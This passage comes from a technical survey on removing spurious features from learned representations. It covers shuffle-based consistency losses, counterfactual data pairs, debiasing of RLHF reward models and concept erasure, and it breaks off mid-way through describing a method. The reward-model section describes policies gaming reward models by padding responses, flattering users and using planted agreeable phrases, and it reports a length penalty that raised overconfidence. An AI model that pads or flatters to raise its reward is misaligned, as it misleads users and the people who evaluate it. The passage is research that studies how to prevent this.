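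Swapping needs at least two environments because the replacement values come from a different environment. A user who doesn't know which columns are spurious also needs several environments to estimate which ones are, for example by finding the directions in which the environments' averages differ most.

### What a shuffle approximates

A random permutation breaks the dependence between the two branches, so each recombined vector is approximately a draw from the product of their marginal distributions. HSIC measures how far the joint distribution of the actual pairs is from this product, while a permutation loss evaluates the predictor on samples from it.

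Intervening to set Z at random would produce the same product distribution, but only if the branches correctly separate core from spurious features and Z doesn't affect the core features. For instance, a noisy scanner affects the core features if it blurs the lungs. Combining its spurious vector with the core vector of a sharp X-ray then doesn't represent the image that the noisy scanner would have taken.

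When both assumptions hold, the consistency version detects failures that independence penalties miss. In the XOR example, the prediction is independent of Z but flips whenever Z does. If the core branch holds U and the spurious branch holds Z, half of random swaps change Z, and each of those changes the prediction. For the classifier that outputs C₁ or C₂ depending on S, 16% of swaps change the prediction, because half of them change S, and C₁ and C₂ differ in 32% of examples. If the consistency loss is zero, no spurious vector that the shuffle can assign to an example changes its prediction.

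Unlike the marginal penalty, a whole-batch shuffle doesn't penalize a perfect predictor on anti-causal data. Each core vector keeps its label, so a predictor that uses only a perfect core feature has zero permutation loss.

The alternative is to shuffle only among examples that share a label. In the toy dataset, this makes the label version useless. C and S are independent given the label, so the shuffled examples have the same frequencies as the originals, and S still agrees with the label 90% of the time. The consistency version still penalises using S, but only 18% of swaps change S, compared with 50% over the whole batch. Shuffling within labels does avoid pairing a core vector with a spurious vector that never occurs with its label, which may keep the combinations more realistic.

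### The empty spurious branch

A permutation loss doesn't ensure that the branches hold the right features. In the toy dataset, suppose the core branch holds S and the spurious branch holds a constant. Shuffling the spurious branch between examples changes nothing, so the consistency loss is zero. The HSIC between the branches is also zero. But the predictor is 90% accurate in training and 10% accurate after the association reverses.

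The label version has the same flaw. With this split, the cross-entropy on the shuffled examples is 0.33, lower than the 0.50 that the C-based predictor gets with the correct split. Putting both C and S in the core branch lowers it further, to 0.25. Training therefore pushes a flexible network to empty the spurious branch, whichever version is used.

CARL's losses allow the redundant branch to be constant, since a constant branch perfectly predicts the average performance for every design. Re-pairing would then have no effect, and the critical branch could keep any shortcut. Adding the re-pairing loss to the other two raised tau by at least 0.02 at the best setting, which is weak evidence that the redundant branch didn't become completely constant during training.

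Lee and colleagues' losses, like those of DisC, penalize an empty branch. After a shuffle, the spurious classifier has to predict the label that came with the spurious vector, which it can't do from a constant. But the branch only has to hold something that predicts the label. Both methods assume that the spurious feature is easier to learn than the core feature. If the core feature is easier, the branches can swap roles, and the weights then favour the spurious feature.

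Recording Z removes this ambiguity, because an additional loss can then train the spurious branch to predict Z. For a balanced binary Z, a constant branch has a cross-entropy of at least 0.69, while a branch that encodes Z can reach zero. This loss forces the spurious branch to encode Z, but the core branch can still encode it too. The table compares three splits, each with a predictor that uses only the core branch and therefore has a consistency loss of zero.

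| Core branch | Spurious branch | Error in predicting Z | HSIC within each label | Prediction loss in training | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | S | 0% | 0 | 0.50 | 80% |
| S | Constant | 50% | 0 | 0.33 | 10% |
| C and S | S | 0% | 0.018 | 0.25 | 10% |

In the last row, the predictor uses the copy of S in the core branch, which the shuffle does not change. Of the three splits, only the correct one both allows Z to be predicted from the spurious branch and has an HSIC of zero within each label. But if Z is recorded, one can penalise the dependence between the core branch and Z directly within each label, and the shuffle then mainly provides more varied training examples.

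If the record of Z is incomplete, the core branch can still contain spurious features even when both losses are zero. For example, if the record identifies the hospital but not which of its two scanners took an X-ray, the spurious branch can predict the recorded Z perfectly while the core branch encodes the difference between the scanners. The spurious branch can also take core features that the core branch lacks. The shuffle then trains the predictor to ignore those features, which lowers accuracy for no benefit.

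### Swaps that change too little or too much

A random swap often replaces a spurious vector with one that has the same value of Z. If Z has two values and 95% of examples share one of them, only 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of swaps change Z, or about 24 in a batch of 256. A predictor that changes its answer every time Z changes would do so in only those swaps, so λ would have to be about ten times larger to penalize it as much as if every swap changed Z. If Z is instead one of ten equally common colours, 90% of swaps change it.

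A user who has recorded Z can choose partners with a different value, so that every swap changes the encoded value. In the 95/5 case, however, this means reusing the 13 or so examples in the batch with the rarer value, and their spurious vectors may not be representative of all examples with that value.

Unlike weighting, shuffling can also produce combinations that are absent from the data, which is useful if those combinations could occur at deployment. If S always agreed with the label, a whole-batch shuffle would still create counterexamples, provided the branches were separate. But nothing in such data indicates which feature belongs in which branch.

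If the combinations can't occur, the shuffle may do harm. Vlontzos and colleagues tested their method on 16,382 pancreas cells, measured with five sequencing technologies. They summarised each cell's gene measurements in a smaller number of components. Five of these varied more between technologies than between cell types, so they treated those five as spurious. They then predicted the activity of the insulin gene, after adding an artificial association between it and one of the five. Swapping the five components between technologies cut the reliance ratio from 3.42 to 0.38, but the error on new technologies rose from 1.74 to 9.12. They attribute the higher error to the swapped rows, which don't resemble the output of any real technology. Drawing rows evenly from the technologies gave an error of 1.64.

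It can be hard to isolate a part of a language model's representation that is safe to swap. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, studied nine models with 1,400 groups of sentences. Each group has a central sentence, such as a question about the official language of France, along with paraphrases of it and sentences with a different meaning. Using half of these variants, they found directions in a model's internal state that vary greatly when the meaning changes and little under paraphrase. They called these directions the invariant part and everything orthogonal to them the nuisance part.

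They then swapped one part at a time between sentences and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities with the KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. As one would hope, swapping the invariant part changed the probabilities least between paraphrases (0.03 to 0.05), more between sentences with different meanings in the same group (0.34 to 0.43), and most between groups (almost 1).

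Swapping the nuisance part noticeably changed the probabilities even between paraphrases, although it should have had little effect. In a plot for one model, the effect grew with depth and was about as large for paraphrases as for sentences with different meanings. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that the nuisance part probably still carries some meaning. Another possible reason is that wording alone affects which token comes next, and their test doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, the nuisance part affects the output despite being orthogonal to the other part, so a consistency loss that forced the output to ignore it would remove information that the model uses.

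### Pairs of inputs

If the branches are hard to separate, one can change the input instead. A laboratory can photograph the same sample with two microscopes, or an editor can put the same bird on a different background. Each pair shows which changes should not affect the prediction, so nobody has to describe the spurious feature or find it in the representation.

*From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data* (Bai, Ji and colleagues, 2025) analyses how many pairs a linear predictor needs and how accurate those pairs have to be. The predictions for the two inputs of a pair, x and x′, are equal when the weight vector θ is orthogonal to x − x′. In the toy dataset, (C, +1) and (C, −1) differ by (0, 2), so requiring equal predictions on this single pair forces the weight on S to zero.

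Suppose the edit also changes the core feature slightly, so that the difference is (0.2, 2). The constraint then makes the weight on S equal to −0.1 times the weight on C. This error is small, and accuracy is still 80%. But if C and S both change by 2, the weights must be equal and opposite, so the predictor can't use C without using S just as much.

With many noisy pairs, requiring exact equality for all of them could rule out every useful predictor. Their method, Noisy Counterfactual Matching, therefore finds the r directions that account for most of the variation in the differences and makes θ orthogonal to those only. They prove a bound for linear causal models in which the shift affects only features that are not causes of the label. If the noise-free pairs cover all the spurious directions and r is at least the number of those directions, then for logistic regression

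loss after the shift ≤ training loss + 2‖θ‖ × √v × ‖ε‖/σ

Here v is the mean squared size of the shift in its largest direction, ‖ε‖ measures the noise in the differences, and σ is the smallest non-zero singular value of the noise-free differences. σ is small if the pairs differ little along one of the spurious directions. The bound holds only if ‖ε‖ is small compared with σ. With exact pairs the last term disappears, so the loss after the shift can't exceed the training loss. If r is too small, the bound gains a term for the spurious directions left out. If r is too large, the constraint removes useful directions as well, which raises the training loss.

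In a simulation with 20 spurious directions, 20 exact pairs were enough to match a model trained on the test distribution. Bai and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on CLIP features to compare different kinds of pairs. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and test accuracy on coloured digits, where the association between colour and label is reversed in the test data.

| Pairs | Coloured digits | Waterbirds, worst group |
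|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 9.3% | 78.1% |
| Random | 17.6% | 26.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.9% | 52.1% |
| Counterfactual | 69.3% | 81.2% |

On the digits, where a model that ignores colour can reach at most 75%, counterfactual pairs helped a great deal. On Waterbirds they added only 3.1 points, while random and nearest-neighbour pairs made performance much worse because the paired images differed in bird as well as background. How a method uses the pairs also matters. MatchDG, an earlier method that matches representations within pairs, reached only 18.1% and 53.6% with counterfactual pairs.

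Bai and colleagues, like Lin and colleagues, argue that the data alone can't show which features are spurious. With paired images, whoever decides which two belong together supplies the missing knowledge.

A person or another model usually has to write the second version of a text, including the edited responses used to train reward models. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) shows that an editor who assumes the most likely explanation of a text can leave out some of the counterfactuals. In the paper's example, 90% of reviewers are straightforward and 10% are sarcastic. Straightforward reviewers use a positive tone for products they like and a negative tone for those they dislike. Sarcastic reviewers use a neutral tone for products they like and a positive tone for those they dislike.

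Suppose an editor has to reverse the reviewer's opinion in a positive review. Making the review negative is right for nine out of ten such reviews, but the tenth is sarcastic and its counterfactual is neutral. If the editor always makes the review negative, a model trained on these edits learns to treat positive and negative versions alike, but may still respond differently to a neutral one. Mouli and colleagues recommend giving editors several possible contexts in proportion to their probability, or all the likely ones.

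The example is a little weaker than it looks. Only a sarcastic reviewer who likes the product writes a neutral review, so editing the neutral reviews as well would turn them into positive ones and supply the missing link, provided the training data includes neutral reviews. Mouli and colleagues also prove the general point with a linear model in which guessing the context does not ensure true invariance. True invariance allows only a constant representation in that model, but edits based on the most likely context allow one that takes two values.

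Generated pairs can test a model as well as train it. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues, 2026) uses a generator trained to change the apparent age and sex of the patient in a chest X-ray while keeping the disease and other characteristics fixed. The generator makes 16 versions of each test image, one for each combination of two sexes and eight ages. The flip rate is the share of these versions on which the classifier's decision differs from its decision on the original image. Computing it doesn't require disease labels.

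To check whether such measures detect bias, they built series of increasingly biased classifiers. Some had a constant added to their scores for women, and others learned from data in which sex or age was associated with the disease. In each repetition, the bias increased in nine steps. Ordinary test loss rose at an average of 6.3 of these steps, while the average loss over the generated versions rose at 8.7.

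The flip rates are harder to interpret. When the classifiers were trained on one hospital dataset and tested on another, the flip rate was 14.3% without added bias and 17.4% with the strongest age bias. The first figure could reflect real reliance on age and sex, or flaws in the generated images. If the generator had learned that older patients are sicker, it might also add signs of disease when it ages a picture, and a classifier that changed its decision would then be right. Treating the disease as a separate input is meant to prevent this, but Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their measures depend on how realistic and causally valid the generator is. They recommend validating the generator separately and continuing to test classifiers on data from other hospitals.

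## Reward models for language models

Developers train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, because no hand-written program can check whether a response is helpful or polite. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and choose one. The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the reward. Under the common Bradley-Terry assumption, annotators prefer the first response with probability 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the first and second responses. Training maximises the probability of the choices the annotators made.

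The developers then train a second language model, the policy, to write responses with high rewards. The objective subtracts β times the KL divergence between the policy and the model it started from, the reference policy. The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

probability of a response ∝ probability under the reference policy × exp(r/β)

Small errors in the reward can therefore have large effects. If β is 0.1 and padding a response adds 0.3 to its reward, training multiplies the odds of the padded version by e³, or about 20.

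Length and flattery become spurious features in a reward model because they predict which responses annotators choose. Longer responses often contain more useful detail, but annotators may also take length itself as a sign of quality, and they may prefer responses that agree with them. A policy trained on the model's rewards learns to pad and flatter. This is a form of reward hacking, since the reward rises without the responses improving. Policy training searches for responses that the reward model overrates, whereas a classifier with a shortcut fails only on the inputs it happens to receive.

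### Penalising differences between bins

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Chaoqi Wang and colleagues use an independence penalty instead of edited pairs because it is hard to rewrite a 100-word response in 50 words without changing anything else. They sort responses into bins by length or another spurious feature and add up the MMD between the rewards in every pair of bins. The sum has 45 terms with 10 bins and 435 with 30.

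In their causal graph, the text determines the annotator's choice, and the spurious feature Z also influences that choice directly. The reasoning behind the signature theorem then implies that an invariant reward is independent of Z over the whole dataset, which justifies the marginal penalty. They also tried a conditional penalty, computed separately among chosen and rejected responses, because a policy is meant to produce chosen responses. This penalty often reduced bias more, although the graph doesn't justify it.

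In one test, they planted a spurious feature by adding "Yes, you are right." to the start of the chosen response with probability 80% and the rejected response with probability 20%. They then trained reward models and policies based on Llama-3 8B and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt.

| Reward model | Prompts with the phrase in all 50 responses |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% |
| Marginal penalty | 62.64% |
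| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

In this test the label determines the phrase, so the causal graph doesn't fit. Kaur and colleagues found that conditional independence is the right constraint for such data. The marginal penalty would penalise even a perfect reward model that ignored the phrase, as in the earlier example where Z agrees with the label 90% of the time.

The improvement may be much smaller than it appears in the table. A prompt counts as free of the problem even if 49 of its 50 responses contain the phrase, so with the conditional penalty the phrase could have appeared in anywhere from 20% to 98% of all responses. The user in these prompts also always suggests the correct answer, so "Yes, you are right." is accurate, and the test doesn't show whether a policy would agree with a false belief.

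In the second set of tests, the policy had to classify reviews from Yelp, IMDB and Amazon as positive or negative. In each training set, every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food on Yelp. The bias score measures how far mentioning the concept shifts the policy towards one answer, and zero is best. The table averages results over three concepts per dataset, ignoring the sign of the bias. The accuracy figures cover only reviews that mention the concept.

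| Reward model | Yelp accuracy | Yelp bias | IMDB accuracy | IMDB bias | Amazon accuracy | Amazon bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 13.9 | 73.9% | 18.2 | 67.0% | 9.9 |
| Marginal penalty | 97.7% | 3.8 | 88.0% | 11.7 | 65.3% | 2.3 |
| Conditional penalty | 98.6% | 0.6 | 57.6% | 6.2 | 82.4% | 1.8 |

The conditional penalty had the lowest average bias on all three datasets, but on IMDB it also lowered accuracy by 16 points, to not far above chance. A policy that guesses at random has no concept bias, so the low bias on IMDB is not much of a success. The penalty's weight may have been too high there, at 0.3 compared with 0.1 on the other two datasets. The gains on Yelp are also hard to interpret. Accuracy rose by almost 30 points whether or not the review mentioned the concept, which seems too large a gain from removing one shortcut, so a poorly trained baseline may partly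 explain it.

The conditional penalty may have an advantage here because the concept is in the prompt, which both candidate answers share. Only the gap between the two answers' rewards affects which one is chosen. Suppose the right and wrong answers' rewards average 3 and 0 for reviews that mention food, and 2 and 1 for other reviews. The overall average is 1.5 for both groups, so the marginal penalty can detect only a difference in spread. The conditional penalty compares 3 with 2 and 0 with 1, so it directly penalises the difference in gaps.

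In the tests on discrimination, the marginal penalty did better than the conditional one. The tests used 35,567 examples of human preferences that mention demographic groups, sorted into 60 bins by age, gender and race. The trained policies then answered questions such as whether a patient should get priority for a kidney transplant. When only a name implied race and gender, the average effect of the demographic attributes was 0.224 with the ordinary reward model, 0.158 with the conditional penalty and 0.107 with the marginal one. When the question stated the attributes outright, both penalties halved the effect, from 0.018 to 0.009. But the conditional penalty increased the effect of gender implied by a name from 0.181 to 0.264.

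Both penalties also did well in tests of length bias. Chaoqi Wang and colleagues trained 60 policies with various numbers of bins and penalty weights, and compared them with 56 policies trained on an ordinary reward model, most of which had an explicit deduction for length. The policies trained with either MMD penalty generally scored higher in comparisons with the starting model. Increasing the penalty weight also moved shorter responses up the reward model's rankings. This is an improvement only until length no longer affects the rankings, after which increasing the weight further creates a bias towards short responses.

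The conditional penalty did best when the researchers had based the association on the label. The marginal penalty did best on discrimination in ordinary preference data, which the researchers' causal graph describes more plausibly. These results agree with the theory, but there are too few experiments to establish a rule.

### What binning hides

The penalty compares bins, so it can't detect dependence inside a bin. If bins are 30 words wide and the reward rises by one point over each bin and then drops back, every bin has the same distribution of rewards. The penalty is zero, but a policy can gain by writing up to the edge of a bin. A smooth network is unlikely to learn this sawtooth, and with ten equal bins over a uniform range, only 1% of the variance in length lies within bins. The last bin is more of a concern because, if it holds everything above a certain length, the penalty misses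 a reward that keeps rising inside it, and the policy can write responses longer than any in the data.

Narrower bins hold fewer examples. The length experiments used batches of 128 pairs, or 256 responses, so 30 equally filled bins would hold fewer than nine responses each. If each GPU computed the penalty on its own 16 pairs, each bin would hold about one response.

Pooling responses to different prompts can completely hide a reward's dependence on length. Let D be the amount of detail a prompt calls for, and let the length of a response be L = D + E, where D and E are independent standard normal variables. Suppose the reward is L − 2D = E − D. Its covariance with L is Var(E) − Var(D) = 0, and because the reward and L are jointly normal, they are independent. MMD and HSIC are therefore both zero, however narrow the length bins. But D is fixed for any single prompt, so the reward rises one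 for one with length, and the longer of two responses always gets the higher reward.

The preference loss doesn't penalize this solution, because the term −2D is the same for both responses to a prompt and cancels out of every comparison. The term doesn't change the best policy either. Subtracting each prompt's average from the rewards and lengths before computing the penalty would stop the term from reducing the penalty.

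Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found a similar problem in a published method that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the estimate. When they applied it to five reward models, the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length on a set of general instructions fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four most advanced models all favoured shorter ones after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. On school mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer responses after the correction.

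### CausalRM: splitting the reward model's representation

Binned MMD requires developers to name the spurious feature in advance, and they may not know which features a policy will exploit. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes CausalRM, which doesn't need this information. A language model turns the prompt and response into an embedding, and two encoders map it to a core branch of 128 numbers and a spurious branch of 512. The reward is a linear function of the core branch alone.

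Training adds three kinds of term to the preference loss. A KL term for each branch limits how much information that branch can hold. A reconstruction loss requires the two branches together to preserve the embedding. An adversary learns to predict the annotators' choices from the spurious branch, and gradient reversal trains the encoder to prevent this.

The adversary removes information about the reward from the spurious branch, but this doesn't by itself remove spurious information from the core branch. Like CausalCLIP's adversary, it may even push features that predict the label, such as length, into the core branch, because the reconstruction loss requires one of the branches to keep them. Limiting the information in the core branch doesn't solve this. In the toy dataset, S carries 0.37 nats of information about the label and C carries 0.19, so a branch with room for only one of them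 would predict the label better by keeping S.

CausalRM nevertheless did well in experiments. The table shows how often each reward model ranked the preferred response higher. ODIN, an earlier method, gives length its own reward output and discards that output before training the policy. Yang and colleagues specified the spurious feature for ODIN and the MMD penalty. For the dialogue columns, they added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected training responses.

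| Reward model | Mathematics, familiar sources | Mathematics, new sources | Dialogue with planted phrase, familiar sources | Dialogue with planted phrase, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 83.0% | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| ODIN | 68.8% | 83.2% | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| MMD penalty | 69.3% | 83.6% | 67.1% | 57.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 70.6% | 61.2% |

On familiar sources, planting the phrase lowered the ordinary model's score by 11.4 points compared with training on clean data, but lowered CausalRM's by only 1.7. Policies trained on CausalRM's rewards solved 74.0% of familiar mathematics problems, compared with 67.8% for those trained on the ordinary model's rewards and 72.5% for the best competing method.

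CausalRM's rewards also varied least with length. Yang and colleagues grouped correct solutions by length and took the standard deviation of the groups' average rewards, which was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for the MMD penalty and 0.12 for ODIN. This is weaker evidence of invariance than it seems, because it compares solutions to different problems. As the example with D and E shows, the average reward across prompts can be the same at every length even when longer responses to the same prompt get higher rewards.

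A test using edits to individual solutions is more convincing. When Yang and colleagues replaced only the final answer of a correct solution with a wrong one, CausalRM's reward fell 86.1% of the time, compared with 65.0% for the ordinary model. The opposite edit raised CausalRM's reward 86.6% of the time and the ordinary model's 63.7% of the time. CausalRM therefore responds more reliably to the correctness of the final answer, which is a core feature. Lengthening a solution without changing its answer would similarly test invariance to length.

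Removing the adversary lowered accuracy on familiar dialogue with the planted phrase from 70.6% to 67.3%, but it isn't clear why the adversary helps. Yang and colleagues credit it with keeping reward information out of the spurious branch, but the reward never uses that branch, so information there couldn't affect the reward directly. The adversary's reversed gradient also changes the language model underneath both branches, which may be why it helps. Removing the KL terms had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy to 46.0%, which is worse than guessing.

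### Guarantees and edited responses

Yang and colleagues also prove that the core factors can be recovered under certain conditions. The text must determine both the core and the spurious factors, the reward must depend only on the core factors, and the data must come from several environments that differ only in the spurious factors. There are three further conditions:

- Every event that depends on the spurious factors has different probabilities in at least two environments.
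- The learned core branch has the same distribution in every environment.
- The true core factors contain everything needed to predict the reward and nothing superfluous, and the learned branch is also sufficient to predict it.

If the learned branch depended on a spurious factor, some event defined by the branch would also depend on that factor. The first condition implies that the event's probability would then differ between environments, which contradicts the second condition. The branch is therefore a function of the core factors alone. The third condition ensures that the branch doesn't map different values of the core factors to the same output, so an invertible function recovers the core factors from it.

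The first condition is very demanding. Suppose a spurious factor is normally distributed with variance 1 in two environments, with mean 0 in one and mean 1 in the other. The factor's distance from 0.5 then has the same distribution in both. A branch could encode that distance and still satisfy the second condition, so the first condition must fail. CausalRM's training also doesn't use environment labels, and no term in its loss enforces the second condition. The theorem therefore describes an ideal representation that this training procedure isn't guaranteed to produce.

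Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, assume that spurious and non-spurious latent variables together generate the text. They prove that the non-spurious variables are identifiable under their model of how text is generated, whether or not the data include a proxy for the spurious variables. This result depends on the assumed generating process, which preference data alone can't confirm.

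Other methods change the training pairs. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), a language model lists the qualities that matter for a prompt, then edits responses to make them better or worse in those qualities. The reward model learns to rank the edited versions and to treat pairs that differ mainly in irrelevant ways as ties. *RRM* (2025) pairs a response to the prompt with a response written for a different prompt, and labels the second as worse. Lamparth and colleagues point out that RRM's guarantee requires the assumed causal graph, faithfulness, and the rule that a response to another prompt is always ranked lower.

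### Training a policy changes the data

All of these methods check for bias on a fixed collection of responses, which Lamparth and colleagues call the audit distribution. A policy trained on the corrected reward produces different responses. Features that were unrelated in the audit data may be correlated in the policy's responses, and responses that were rare may become common. A reward that is independent of length in the audit data can therefore depend on length in the policy's responses.

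Correcting a reward model for one spurious feature may make the policy rely on another, which is called reward bias substitution. Corrections can be classified by how the policy trained on the corrected reward differs from the one trained on the original reward, both in true quality and in spurious features that the correction didn't target.

Their linear example shows how the outcome depends on the reference policy. The original reward is length + confidence + quality, the corrected reward is confidence + quality, and the true reward is quality alone. In the reference policy's responses, each feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and confidence and quality are uncorrelated. With β = 1, removing length from the reward subtracts each other feature's correlation with length from the policy's average for that feature.

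| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

All four rows can have the same audit data, because the audit responses don't have to come from the reference policy. The original reward, the corrected reward, the true reward and every feature then have the same joint distribution in each row, so any score computed from them is also the same. Lamparth and colleagues use this kind of construction to prove that no score on the audit data can distinguish the four outcomes, even a score that uses the true reward of every response. Such scores include ranking accuracy on a benchmark and the value of an HSIC or MMD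 penalty.

The proof doesn't apply if the audit responses come from the reference policy. In that case, one could predict the new policy's averages by weighting each response by exp(r/β), but this rarely works in practice. If the rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of three times β, the effective sample size is about 0.01% of the number of responses, or about one for 10,000 responses.

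Scores based only on rankings also fail to reflect the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as dividing β by 10. Scale matters for an MMD penalty with a fixed kernel, because a reward model can lower the penalty by shrinking its rewards. The policy then stays closer to the reference policy and may appear less biased only because it has been optimised less.

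### An experiment with a length penalty

Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated substitution by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a public reward model. They subtracted λ from each reward for every 100 tokens in the response, and trained four policies at each value of λ (0, 4 and 8).

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
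| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

AUROC is the chance that the model's stated confidence is higher for a random right answer than for a random wrong one, so 0.5 would mean its confidence is uninformative. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a multiple-choice benchmark would not have shown the damage. Confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their original levels after training without the length penalty, so the penalty caused the decline.

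It is less certain why accuracy fell. Reward models tend to favour confident responses, and removing hedges is an easy way to shorten a response, so the model may have learned to gain reward through confidence instead of length, as Lamparth and colleagues suggest. But confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 0.15. Shorter responses may instead have reduced accuracy by giving a small model less room to work out an answer.

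They expected that the penalty might also increase sycophancy. In 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for model and prompt, so a preference for short responses could favour endorsement. But in the training experiment, the penalty didn't significantly change how often the model gave in to a user.

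Lamparth and colleagues classified 30 published works on correcting bias in preference learning, and none reported enough evidence to establish success. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence came from Lamparth and colleagues' own re-evaluation. Twelve others showed that a trained policy had improved but didn't report the effect on an adequate set of other spurious features. The remaining 13 didn't measure the change in the policy's true quality. None of the 30 measured confidence in the trained policy's responses.

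### Does this apply to HSIC and MMD penalties?

The experiment deducted reward for length instead of using an independence penalty, so it rewarded every cut, even when a response was already short. A reward that is independent of length within each prompt gives no such incentive, so it might not have made the model overconfident. The result is more relevant when an independence penalty overcorrects and starts to favour short responses, as the length correction did within prompts. No experiment has yet measured confidence or trivia accuracy after training a policy with an HSIC or MMD penalty on length.

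The impossibility proof carries over more directly. In the linear example, suppose length, confidence and quality are independent in the audit data. The corrected reward, confidence + quality, is then independent of length, so its HSIC and MMD are zero. But in responses from the third-row policy, the reward's covariance with length is −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2. Even a perfect independence penalty would be zero for this reward on the audit data, and the policy's responses would still become more confident and lower in quality.

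Retraining a reward model with a penalty could also make it substitute one spurious feature for another, even before any policy is trained. Subtracting the length term leaves the rest of the reward unchanged, but a model trained with a penalty can rely more on other features that predict the annotators' choices. If confident wording predicts those choices, relying on it reduces the preference loss more when the model can't use length. CausalRM, which works without a named spurious feature, might avoid this substitution, but it might also leave several spurious features in the core branch.

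Some of the evidence that Lamparth and colleagues ask for exists for both methods. *Beyond Reward Hacking* tested trained policies, and CausalRM's policies solved more mathematics problems, which is a direct measure of quality. But each test for a specific bias in these papers measured only the feature that the researchers had targeted or planted, and CausalRM's length test used existing solutions rather than ones the trained policy had written.

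### Testing on the policy's own responses

The proposed remedy is to run the corrected reward model against a fixed reference policy and examine the responses it selects. This can be done with a short training run or with best-of-N sampling, in which the policy generates N responses to each prompt and the one the reward model scores highest is kept. Researchers should repeat the test with the original reward model, then report the change in true quality and in at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using two or more reference policies from different model families, since the reference policy alone can determine the outcome. They also recommend reporting the scale of the rewards before and after the correction, and checking the result after removing differences in reward between prompts.

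This information is provably sufficient to distinguish the four outcomes, because they are defined by the quantities that the researcher now measures. In practice, the true reward is rarely available for open-ended responses, so researchers have to use a substitute such as trivia accuracy. Averages can also miss a change, for example if a policy becomes overconfident on hard questions and hesitant on easy ones. A correction that passes has been cleared only for the listed features.

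Developers could also use the same responses in training. The marginal penalty needs only rewards and a record of Z, not annotators' choices, so they could recompute it on the policy's latest responses and update the reward model before training the policy further. Length is easy to record for every new response, but measuring confidence and flattery would require a classifier, which could rely on shortcuts of its own.

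## Erasing an attribute from frozen embeddings

Concept erasure applies a separate map to a network's embeddings, the vectors it computes from each text or image, to remove an attribute Z such as the writer's gender. It doesn't change the network itself, so developers can use it when they can't retrain. The erased embeddings then stay fixed, so anyone can test them by training new predictors to recover Z.

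### Linear guardedness

Embeddings linearly guard an attribute Z if, under any convex loss, no linear predictor of Z from the embeddings does better than a constant. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this holds exactly when the average embedding is the same for every value of Z, or equivalently when every coordinate of the embedding has zero covariance with Z. Equal averages are enough because, with a convex loss, replacing each embedding with the average for its value of Z never increases a linear predictor's expected loss. If those averages are equal, the predictor gets the same input every time, so its output is constant.

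The paper's method, LEACE, removes the covariance with a single formula. It rescales the embeddings so that all directions have equal variance, projects out the directions that covary with Z, and undoes the rescaling. Of all affine maps that achieve guardedness, it changes the embeddings least in mean squared distance.

Z can be easy to recover even when the average embedding is the same for every value of Z. Suppose an embedding has two independent coordinates, a and b, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Let Z be 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The average embedding is (0, 0) for both values of Z, so LEACE would change nothing, but the product ab reveals Z exactly. Even a linear rule can recover some information about Z, since answering "match" only when a + b exceeds 1 is right for three of the four points. This is possible because linear guardedness limits how low the loss of a linear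 score can go, but doesn't limit the accuracy of every cut-off applied to that score.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, use four clusters like these to show that the predictions of a classifier for another task can reveal Z. If the task has one class for each cluster, a linear softmax classifier can separate the classes, and its predicted class then determines Z.

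Nonlinear guardedness requires that no function of the embedding can predict Z better than a constant. This is equivalent to independence between the embedding and Z.

### Obliviator, step by step

Some earlier methods compute kernel features of an embedding and then remove the directions that covary with Z. In the example, suppose the features are a, b and ab. Only ab covaries with Z, so a linear eraser removes it and keeps a and b. A predictor can then recover Z by multiplying a and b. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) makes the general objection that erasure in a kernel space protects only against predictors that are linear in that space. Its method, Obliviator, instead minimises the HSIC between Z and the eraser's output, so the kernel acts on the embedding that a later predictor would receive.

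Write φ for the original embedding, φᵢ for the input to stage i, and ψ for the output of a small neural network, the encoder. Each stage has two steps:

1. The encoder learns to turn φᵢ into ψ by minimising HSIC(ψ, Z) − τ₁ HSIC(ψ, φ) − τ₂ HSIC(ψ, φᵢ) − τ₃ HSIC(ψ, Y), where the τs are weights.
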